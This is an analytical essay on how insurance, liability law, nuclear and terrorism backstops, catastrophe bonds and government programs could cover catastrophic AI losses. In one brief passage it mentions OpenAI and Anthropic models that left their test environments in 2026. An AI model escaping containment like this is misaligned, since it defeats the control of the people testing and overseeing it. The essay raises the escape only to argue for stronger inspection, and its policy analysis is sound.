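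They explain convincingly how insurers set prices. Their account of cyber insurance's overall effect is weaker, because they do not measure how many attacks would have succeeded if nobody had bought it.

Schwarcz had already made a broader case with Kenneth Abraham in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they do so often. They argue, among other things, that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $30 million developing a precaution that cuts a customer's expected claims by $20 million a year. If it keeps the customer for five years at the old premium, it gains $70 million. But if the customer leaves after one year for a competitor that spent nothing on the precaution and charges a lower premium, the first insurer loses $10 million.

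They also object that a retention is not a tool of insurance, because it gives the customer a reason to be careful only by leaving part of the loss uninsured. Trout accepts this but thinks that even a small retention can change behavior more than its size suggests.

### Trout's reply

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and agree on a few safeguards that everyone should have. An AI insurer could test its customers' models in a similar way from the start.

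This is a fair answer to the complaint about questionnaires, but the comparison with AI is limited. An insurer can scan a company's websites from outside, but it needs a developer's cooperation to see how the developer trains a model, protects it from theft or contains it during testing. The developers with the most to hide would also be the least likely to choose an insurer that asked for this access.

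Trout's second answer is that even crude premiums help. If premiums are proportional to how widely a company deploys its AI, doubling deployment about doubles the premium. The company may then expand more slowly, and less activity generally means fewer accidents. This would be useful if competition is making developers release products too fast. But it would slow careful and careless developers alike, and the premium would have to be enormous to slow a developer with tens of billions in revenue.

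Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But an insurer can profit from careless customers if it charges them high enough premiums, so profitability doesn't show whether customers suffer fewer attacks.

Although their titles suggest disagreement, both sides want companies to disclose more about incidents and safeguards. According to Trout, even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be good at preventing losses. Trout's main example of such insurers comes from nuclear power.

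### Inspecting nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides liability insurance to nuclear plant operators, has permanent staff engineers who inspect and rate each plant, and the rating affects the plant's premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is owned by the plant operators. It insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects and grades plants and shares the best practices it finds.

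INPO relies mostly on embarrassment, since managers do not like their peers to see a bad grade. But Trout describes how INPO also got two top executives at one plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. INPO's grades now affect NEIL's premiums too.

Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold while the plants have produced more electricity, and gives insurers much of the credit. Insurers may deserve some of it, but they had covered the industry's liability for more than twenty years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) only after the accident. Fear of another accident, and of the government's response to one, could explain much of the improvement.

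The federal regulator also inspected the same plants and could revoke an operator's license. No comparable group of American reactors ran without insurance or without regulation, so nobody can say how many accidents the insurers prevented. Three Mile Island does not prove that inspections failed, because there might have been more such accidents without them. Storage tanks provide better evidence of insurance's effect because there are many of them and researchers can compare leaks under different insurance arrangements.

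Another reason to be cautious about the nuclear power example is that supporters of regulation by insurance naturally choose industries where insurers did something interesting. They are unlikely to choose one where insurers collected premiums for decades and never visited a customer.

The nuclear example still shows what serious inspection takes. An AI insurer would need engineers who could enter a developer's offices, examine how it contains a model during testing, and cancel the policy if they were not satisfied. Such inspections might have helped with the OpenAI and Anthropic models that left their test environments in 2026.

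### When each insurer sees one link

A nuclear plant has one operator, and American law makes that operator's insurance pay for almost any accident there. In the running example, the company that can take the precaution is not the one that suffers the loss.

Suppose proper testing of its updates would cost the model developer $20 million a year and remove a 1 percent yearly chance of the $10 billion loss. This testing would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year. But most of the loss is the deployers' lost income, which they generally cannot recover from a developer they have no contract with. If the developer would owe only $1 billion of the total, testing would save its insurer an average of at most $10 million a year. The developer won't spend $20 million to get a premium discount of that size.

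The deployers and their insurers would gain the other $90 million, but those insurers don't insure the developer, so they can't adjust its premium. Each deployer's share is about $45,000 a year. Its insurer will find it easier to ask the deployer for a backup system than to organize 1,999 others to pay for the developer's testing.

Weil and Arnold (2025) told a group advising California on AI policy that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they do unless the law makes them liable for it. Compulsory liability insurance would not have helped here, because the developer was never liable for the missing $9 billion.

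Insurers can also save money by making another party's insurer pay. Suppose the software firm's insurer faces a 2 percent yearly chance of having to pay its full $50 million limit. It could spend $1 million a year helping the firm check updates and cut that chance to 1 percent. This would reduce its expected claims by only $500,000 a year, so it would lose money, even though halving the chance of a $10 billion disaster is worth $100 million a year to everyone together. If the insurer instead waited until a claim came, $5 million in legal fees might give it an even chance of passing the $50 million to the developer's insurer. The legal fees would be an excellent investment for the insurer but would not prevent any harm.

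Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, especially when insurers help customers hide evidence. In a subtler version, an insurer that covers a whole industry might prefer that nobody invent new safety practices. Industry custom counts in negligence cases, so a new practice can make every company that lacks it look careless.

Trout favors making one party liable for certain catastrophes whether or not it was at fault, and compares this to workers' compensation. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over those years, so it is hard to know how much the change in liability contributed.

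Making the developer alone responsible would end many arguments about blame, but it would also give the software firm less reason to check updates and the hospital less reason to keep a paper backup. Trout's model concentrates on accidents that only one party can prevent, so it mostly leaves this problem out. Large AI losses will often be accidents that several parties could have prevented, and the model is least complete for these.

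### Attackers and exclusions

Insurers can't discourage attackers by raising their premiums. They can only make their customers harder to attack, and insurance may even attract criminals. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs can demand more if they know that an insurer will pay. Trout notes that the few insurers who dominate the kidnap market have worked hard to limit this effect. In cyber insurance, where many companies compete, insurers have found it harder to coordinate.

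Better security at one business can also send attackers to another. If a retailer's insurer requires stronger defenses and the gang robs a different shop instead, the insurer has saved money but the public has gained nothing. If the model developer fixed the flaw, everyone would be protected, which is another reason the developer's weak incentive to do so matters.

When insurers exclude AI losses, the effect depends on who ends up with the risk. If a developer as rich as Anthropic loses its cover for a $10 billion loss, it has to pay any damages itself. This removes the moral hazard, and the developer may well become more careful. If a software firm with $50 million loses its cover for the same loss, it can pay at most half a percent of the damage, and the victims bear nearly all the rest.

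CSIS describes the current exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal", because insurers are refusing to cover the risk when they could set standards for it. It also argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they cannot insure. That is true if a lender or a large customer requires proof of insurance. A small software firm whose customers never ask for it can carry on as before, and its insurer no longer has any reason to inspect it.

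### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil wants the courts to deal directly with losses that no company or insurer could pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with experts who see tort law as a stopgap until governments regulate AI. He has argued elsewhere that liability leaves the details of safety to the companies, which know more about their models than officials do.

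Nobody can sue after human extinction, and suing a bankrupt company recovers little. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer would pay them after a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil explains that the court would estimate how likely the worse outcomes were when the company released the system, multiply each likelihood by the size of the harm, and spread the total across the cases that do reach court.

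For example, the developer with $10 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. It could never pay $90 billion of that, which averages out to $90 million a year in unpaid damage. Suppose it also has a 3 percent chance each year of a near miss that does $200 million of damage. If courts add $3 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, the developer will pay an average of $90 million a year in punitive damages, the same as the average unpaid damage.

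Now suppose the $20 million precaution halves the chance of both kinds of accident. It saves the developer an average of $45 million in punitive damages, $3 million in ordinary damages for near misses, and the original $5 million. The total is $53 million, so the developer will take the precaution even without a $100 billion insurance policy.

American law would have to change first. Weil acknowledges that courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards well above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In this example, the $3 billion in punitive damages is 15 times the $200 million in compensation.

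A limit of nine times would reduce the developer's benefit from $53 million to $35 million, which is still enough for it to take the precaution. But if the near miss did only $20 million of damage, the limit would reduce the benefit to about $8 million, and the developer would not take the precaution. The limit therefore weakens the proposal most when a company was very lucky, which is when Weil would most like to punish it.

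Measuring the risk is an even harder problem, because experts disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a jury would have to choose between them. AXRP quotes Weil's answer that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not consistently guess too high or too low, because companies would still expect to pay roughly the right amount. That is correct if the condition holds, but consistent errors seem quite likely. If juries usually put the chance of the $100 billion accident at a tenth of its true value, the developer's benefit falls to $12.5 million and the precaution is no longer worth taking. Juries could also guess too high, because a disaster seems more likely to people who have just heard about a near miss.

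A developer could also train its model not to make the small mistakes that lead to lawsuits, but leave a more dangerous tendency in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that this is a real danger and suggests awarding the largest punitive damages where preventing the small accident would also tend to prevent the large one. A poorly contained model that breaks into one company would qualify, but a chatbot that invents a refund policy probably would not. This improves the proposal, but the jury would also have to estimate how much preventing the small accident reduces the risk of the large one. It also does nothing about a catastrophe that has no near miss before it.

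Finally, somebody has to decide which losses are too large to insure. Weil's paper set the threshold at $1 trillion. In the interview, Weil suggested starting nearer $10 billion, about the most that insurance policies tend to cover, and letting a company show that it could buy more coverage. The lower figure makes more sense because, with a $1 trillion threshold, a $100 billion loss would count as insurable and add nothing to the punitive damages, even though the developer in the example could pay only a tenth of it.

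The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the announcement of a later talk by Weil, combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. But the insurance might not cover the punitive damages. Some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay them, on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. The developer in the example could pay a $3 billion award from its own $10 billion, but the software firm could not, so a court that tried to punish the firm for a near miss would only make it bankrupt sooner.

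## What could cover losses private insurers will not?

A court can order a bankrupt company to pay more than it has, but the victims will not receive the money. Beyond the limits that private insurers will sell, compensation has to come from the AI industry as a whole, from investors or from taxpayers. If nobody settles in advance which cause determines who pays, victims may wait years while the payers argue, even when the money is available. And if someone else pays for everything, the companies that could prevent the loss have less reason to do so.

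### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electric utilities wanted to build reactors and no insurer could cover the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a claim in four steps:

1. **The operator takes responsibility.** According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation they must also waive most of their legal defenses. A victim can still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance covers the valve maker too. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies the act protects, calls this the "omnibus" feature. One federal court hears all the claims.
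2. **Private insurers pay first.** Each site carries $500 million of liability cover.
3. **The whole industry pays next.** Every large reactor in the country owes up to about $158 million, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.
4. **Congress decides about the rest.**

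Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13 billion for the industry's layer of coverage is out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* confirms the higher figure.

They also describe the government as paying for the third layer, and CSIS says the government backs the other two, but the act commits it to less. The text, in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, caps the industry's liability at the sum of the private and industry layers. If a court finds that damage may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress at least one compensation plan within 90 days. Congress will then "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly, which could include taxing the nuclear industry. But the act sets no money aside, so compensation above the cap would depend on a future vote. The government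 has made firmer commitments to small reactors, which it covers until the total reaches $560 million, and to the Department of Energy's nuclear contractors, which it covers up to $16.6 billion per accident.

The act leaves insurers little reason to argue about causes, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents and one special policy covers them. AI insurers have written similar exclusions, but nobody has yet created a policy to cover the excluded losses.

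It is less certain that the money would cover a major accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, and no accident has reached the industry's layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of payment that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

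Suppose Congress copied the scheme for AI. With five large developers in place of 95 reactors, each would have to promise $3 billion to raise $15 billion. The bill for the attack on the 2,000 deployers, and for a catastrophe ten times as large, would then look like this:

| Who pays | $10 billion attack | $100 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The five developers together | $9.5 billion | $15 billion |
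| Left for Congress to decide | Nothing | $84.5 billion |

The largest developers could afford $3 billion more easily than most utilities could. Slow payment might be a bigger problem for the online retailer. The nuclear scheme limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry, and at that rate the developers would need more than four years to pay $9.5 billion. The act lets the regulator ask Congress to advance the money and collect it from the operators later, with interest. An AI scheme would need something similar, because a retailer that has lost $5 million may go out of business before four years have passed.

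### Making the developer alone responsible

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear approach to companies that train the most advanced models. It would cover "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for these events, and its liability would be exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure it.

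This would remove most of the disputes in the running example. The patient would sue one company instead of three. The developer could not argue in its defense that it had tested the update carefully, that the attackers broke the chain of causation, or that the software firm should have caught the flaw. No jury would divide the blame, and one insurance program would pay. The remaining questions would be whether the attack counted as a critical AI occurrence and how much each victim lost.

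How much the scheme helped would depend on how the law was written. The retailer lost only sales, so it would recover nothing unless the law covered purely financial losses. If the law excluded claims arising from an act of war, as even the nuclear scheme does, payment could again depend on who the attackers were. If a foreign developer had published the model for anyone to download, courts might be unable to reach any responsible company.

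The main objection is that the scheme relieves deployers of responsibility for losses they can sometimes prevent more cheaply than the developer. Suppose a backup checkout system costs a retailer $4,000 a year and would reduce its loss in an attack from $5 million to $1 million. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 percent, the backup prevents an average of $40,000 of losses a year, ten times its cost. Testing will not find every flaw, so the backup would be worth having even if the developer were very careful. But a retailer that expects the developer to pay for all its losses has no reason to buy one.

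Trout accepts that businesses using AI can reduce harm, but cites research suggesting that their role shrinks as models become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than users do. This argument is convincing for a hidden security flaw, which the retailer could not have found, but less convincing for the damage that follows, because the retailer controls how long it can trade without the software.

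The proposal lets the developer argue that a claimant failed to limit its own loss, so a retailer without a backup might recover only $1 million. The same argument would not work against the patient, who did nothing wrong. The hospital that kept no paper records would owe her nothing, because she could not sue it.

A possible solution is to let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability typically controls only whom the victims may sue, and the company that pays them can usually still claim against others. The insurers would still dispute the causes, but the patient would already have her money. This seems better than shielding the hospital completely, even though it saves less in legal costs.

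The cap is also controversial. Trout argues that developers can never pay more than they have, so a cap set well above what they have, and backed by insurance, would be better than the current situation. Trout also expects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That may be right, but the coverage insurers currently sell to the largest developers is a tiny fraction of $200 billion.

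### Requiring insurance that nobody sells

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay the damages they owe. Trout suggests that the developers most likely to win the race are those that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory insurance might correct this bias, since a premium would make them pay for that danger now. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms.

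But a law that required $20 billion of cover tomorrow would amount to a ban if insurers refused to sell it. The nuclear act avoids this by requiring the most cover that private insurers offer "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so the requirement grows with the market. The regulator can also accept a company's own assets as proof that it can pay. An AI law on this model might at first require only a few hundred million dollars of insurance. A developer as rich as Anthropic could show that it has the assets to cover the rest, but the software firm could not.

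American lawmakers have so far moved faster on inspection than on insurance. CSIS reports that Illinois and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside audits. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire a licensed verification organization to check their safety measures every six months. These audits would help an insurer set a price, but the audit requirements do not oblige a developer to buy a policy.

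An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would give developers that pass such checks a presumption that they are not liable for the harms the checks covered. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. This would make developers cheaper to insure mainly by leaving more of the loss with the people they injure. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for companies that hold a certificate.

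### Terrorism cover after September 11

The government can also support insurers without changing liability law. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. Under the act, insurers must offer terrorism cover, customers may decline it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress moves to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act until 2034* (2026).

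The Treasury pays only if its secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism. The attackers must have been trying to coerce the public or influence the government, and insured losses must exceed $5 million. Courts cannot review the secretary's decision. Once the industry's losses pass $200 million, each insurer covers its own losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

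If insurers owed the 2,000 deployers $10 billion and their combined 20 percent deductibles came to $3 billion, the Treasury would pay $5.6 billion and the insurers $4.4 billion. The Treasury would pay only if the attackers had a political aim. TRIA can apply to a cyberattack, as CSIS notes, but an attack by a gang seeking ransom would not qualify, nor would a faulty update that caused the same damage.

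Certification replaces a long trial over responsibility with one official's decision. It would not help the retailer if its policy excluded AI failures, because the Treasury only shares losses that policies already cover. An AI version of TRIA would therefore have to require insurers to offer AI cover, as the original does for terrorism.

Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism insurance program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the Treasury's protection. The government can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policies, so taxpayers might not bear the whole cost. But a surcharge on all policyholders gives no individual business a reason to be safer. The program is also untested because it has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization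 Bill* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Mike Flood.

TRIA is due to expire on December 31, 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). Both bills add seven years but differ on key thresholds, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026). On October 5, the Senate's bill was "held at the desk", meaning that it had not gone to a committee. That is the latest step listed in LegiList's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026).

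The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029 and set deadlines for the decision, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The Treasury would have to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and decide within another 90 days. A deadline would matter even more after an AI failure, when thousands of small businesses might be waiting for the decision.

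If a temporary program lapses, businesses can suddenly lose cover. When TRIA briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions already on file with state regulators took effect automatically and businesses lost their terrorism cover without notice, according to *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation*, from the Office of Senator Mike Crapo. Insurers now have thousands of AI exclusions on file. If they tied those exclusions to a federal AI program in the same way, a delay by Congress in renewing it could remove the cover overnight.

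### An insurer owned by the developers

AI developers could pool their money. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, like the one nuclear plant operators set up after Three Mile Island. Members would agree on safety practices, pay for shared research and inspect one another. Commercial insurers could contribute expertise, but Trout and colleagues do not expect them to supply most of the money.

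A related idea is shared residual liability. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer that caused it, the law would make the other developers pay what it still owed. The other developers would therefore gain from that developer's precautions. In the earlier example, a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve a 0.1 percent yearly chance of $100 billion of damage, but it would save a developer with $10 billion an average of only $5 million a year. If four other developers owed the remaining $90 billion, the same precaution would save them a combined average of $45 million a year.

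That is about $11 million each, so none of the four would pay the $20 million alone. Together they would gain by paying for the precaution, or by forcing the developer to take it. A mutual would give them a way to agree on this, which is a good reason to combine the two ideas.

Careful developers would object that they were paying for careless ones. They might also use the mutual's rules to keep new competitors out, since they might have to pay each newcomer's debts. Rivals would be reluctant to show one another how they train their models. A mutual could employ outside inspectors who kept these details secret, but members would still have to trust the inspectors.

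The small number of members is harder to overcome. Suppose five developers put $4 billion each into a mutual. The $10 billion attack would use up half the fund, and a weakness shared by all five companies' models could empty it. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every leading developer's reputation, which Trout and colleagues see as a reason for the companies to police one another. But the companies might also be unable to refill the fund, because customers and investors might leave the whole industry at once. The nuclear industry has some protection from this because people still need electricity after an accident.

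A mutual would not settle the dispute over causes either. It would pay only what its members owed, so the retailer would still need a law making the developer liable for lost sales.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the AI and insurance industries. Investors put cash into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a catastrophe meets the bond's conditions, the cash goes towards the losses and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends. Because the cash is set aside in advance, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

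AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers and estimates what they would cost. It assumes investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top because the risk is new. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers spent $10 million each, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

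That would pay at most a twentieth of the losses in the running example. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but existing markets give little support for this. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Price is also a serious obstacle, because the AI bonds would cost around 50 times as much per dollar of cover as nuclear liability insurance. According to the NRC, the operator of a site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy.

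Most catastrophe bonds attract investors because an earthquake does not usually move the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so the bonds would lose money just as investors' technology shares fell. AI Frontiers points out that a fund could hold the bonds and bet against those shares. Some funds would do so, but they would want higher interest to cover the cost of this protection.

The bonds' price would be a weak signal of how dangerous investors think AI is, although supporters hope the bonds would reveal this. By the proposal's figures, investors in past catastrophe bonds have wanted to be paid the expected loss plus another two to five times that amount. A bond paying 12 percent could therefore mean that investors expect to lose anywhere from 2 to 4 percent a year. AI Frontiers says that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers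 or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the contract, or suspected that the developer knew something they did not.

The proposal would link each developer's interest payments to an independent index of its safety practices, similar to a credit rating, so that safer developers would pay less. This could work if the index measured the right things. But Gabriel Weil, in a criticism of AI auditing that CSIS discusses, warns that developers who choose and pay their own examiners will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The organization that runs the index would therefore need to choose the examiners.

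### Paying when a meter crosses a line

A bond or policy can avoid the dispute over causes by paying when something measurable happens. Farmers can buy insurance that pays if rainfall falls below a set level, without anyone inspecting their fields. A similar AI policy might pay the retailer $50,000 for every hour that a named model provider is offline, starting with the seventh. After a 30-hour outage, the retailer would receive $1.2 million, whether a flaw, an attacker or a foreign state had caused it.

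The retailer also still has a reason to limit its losses, because the payment does not depend on them. If it has a backup and keeps trading, it still receives the $1.2 million, whereas ordinary insurance would pay it less because it lost less.

The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment does not match the loss. In the running example, the attackers shut down the deployers through the software firm's product, and the model provider might have stayed online. The retailer would then lose $5 million and receive nothing. A different trigger, such as an outage of the software firm's product, would have worked, but the retailer would have had to choose it beforehand, so basis risk is worst for AI failures that nobody has anticipated.

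AI Frontiers compares this with two other triggers for bonds. A bond could pay once a court awards damages, which would match the developer's liability closely but might take years. It could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove which company was at fault, but each developer would have less reason to be safe because its competitors' failures could also trigger the payment. Somebody would also have to decide which losses counted as AI losses, which Allianz and other insurers already struggle to do.

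As a compromise, the proposal would set the money aside as soon as a specified technical failure occurs and release it after a court decides who is liable. That protects investors from paying for a false alarm, but it brings back the delay. The retailer would benefit more from receiving a modest sum at once, based on the outage, and claiming the rest in the ordinary way.

### The government as insurer of last resort

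A large enough disaster would exceed all of these funds. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, which is more than the federal government spends in a year. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, $16 billion from the industry would cover almost none of the losses.

After a catastrophic AI loss, the government would come under great pressure to help, whatever it had said beforehand. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government already insures AI companies for free, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let an essential industry collapse. On this view, a formal program would let the government set conditions and collect fees for a risk it already bears.

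Gregory Allen's 2026 paper for CSIS proposes that the United States cover catastrophic AI losses through a program modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Each company would bear the first losses, an industry fund would pay next, and federal money would come last. Allen recommends that Congress prepare the program now but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting the amounts. The law would specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. Allen warns that otherwise litigation over these questions could take up the program's first decade.

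Even a clear definition could delay payment if it required a particular technical failure. In the running example, the developer and the software firm might disagree for years about whether the flaw was in the model. It would be easier to certify that losses had passed a set total, such as $5 billion within a week among businesses that used the same product. The program could then pay the victims before the companies resolved who was at fault.

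In May 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. But even an unused backstop can have a cost. Suppose the government promises to pay the $90 billion that the developer in the earlier example could not. If the disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the promise is worth $90 million a year, even in years when nothing happens. A developer that gets this promise for free is receiving a subsidy and may take more risks as a result.

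According to CSIS, China is also involving the state, but to get companies to adopt priority technologies faster. Guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk reserve to support specialized insurance in those technologies, CSIS reports. A reserve like this adds money, but it gives companies a reason to be careful only if the insurance it supports costs more for careless companies.

Setting the right fee is difficult. In the nuclear program, the government based its fees on a plant's power. The act's basic rate is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat, or $90,000 for a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts. Trout objects that this fee did nothing to encourage safer operation, because an operator could lower it only by building a smaller reactor.

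Trout proposes instead charging AI developers a fee for each large training run, set by asking experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters are. To encourage honest answers, the government would score them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts choose "1 in 1,000" and the average prediction was 10 percent, that answer scores ln(30/10), or about 1.1. If 40 percent choose an answer that was predicted to get 60 percent, it scores about −0.4.

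The method works because people who hold a view tend to expect others to share it, so an honest answer is likely to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Developers would still want to understate the danger, since a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure most of the experts were independent.

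Even if everybody answers honestly, they may all be wrong. The scores reward people for reporting what they believe, and there is no record of past disasters to check those beliefs against. A fair fee for the $90 billion payment would be $9 million a year if the experts put its yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, and $900 million if they put it at 1 in 100. A developer charged this way would know that the government wanted it to be safer, but its fee might depend more on changes in expert opinion than on anything it did.

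The fees would help pay for safety research, under a formula that favors projects several developers support. For each project, the government would add up the square roots of the contributions, square the sum, and pay the difference between that amount and what the developers gave. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would reward research useful to the whole industry, although developers could cheat by agreeing to fund each other's projects. Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing.

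No scheme can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout notes that governments are as judgment-proof as companies against that risk. These arrangements could help only through measures taken beforehand, such as inspections, safety research and fees high enough to make a developer reconsider.
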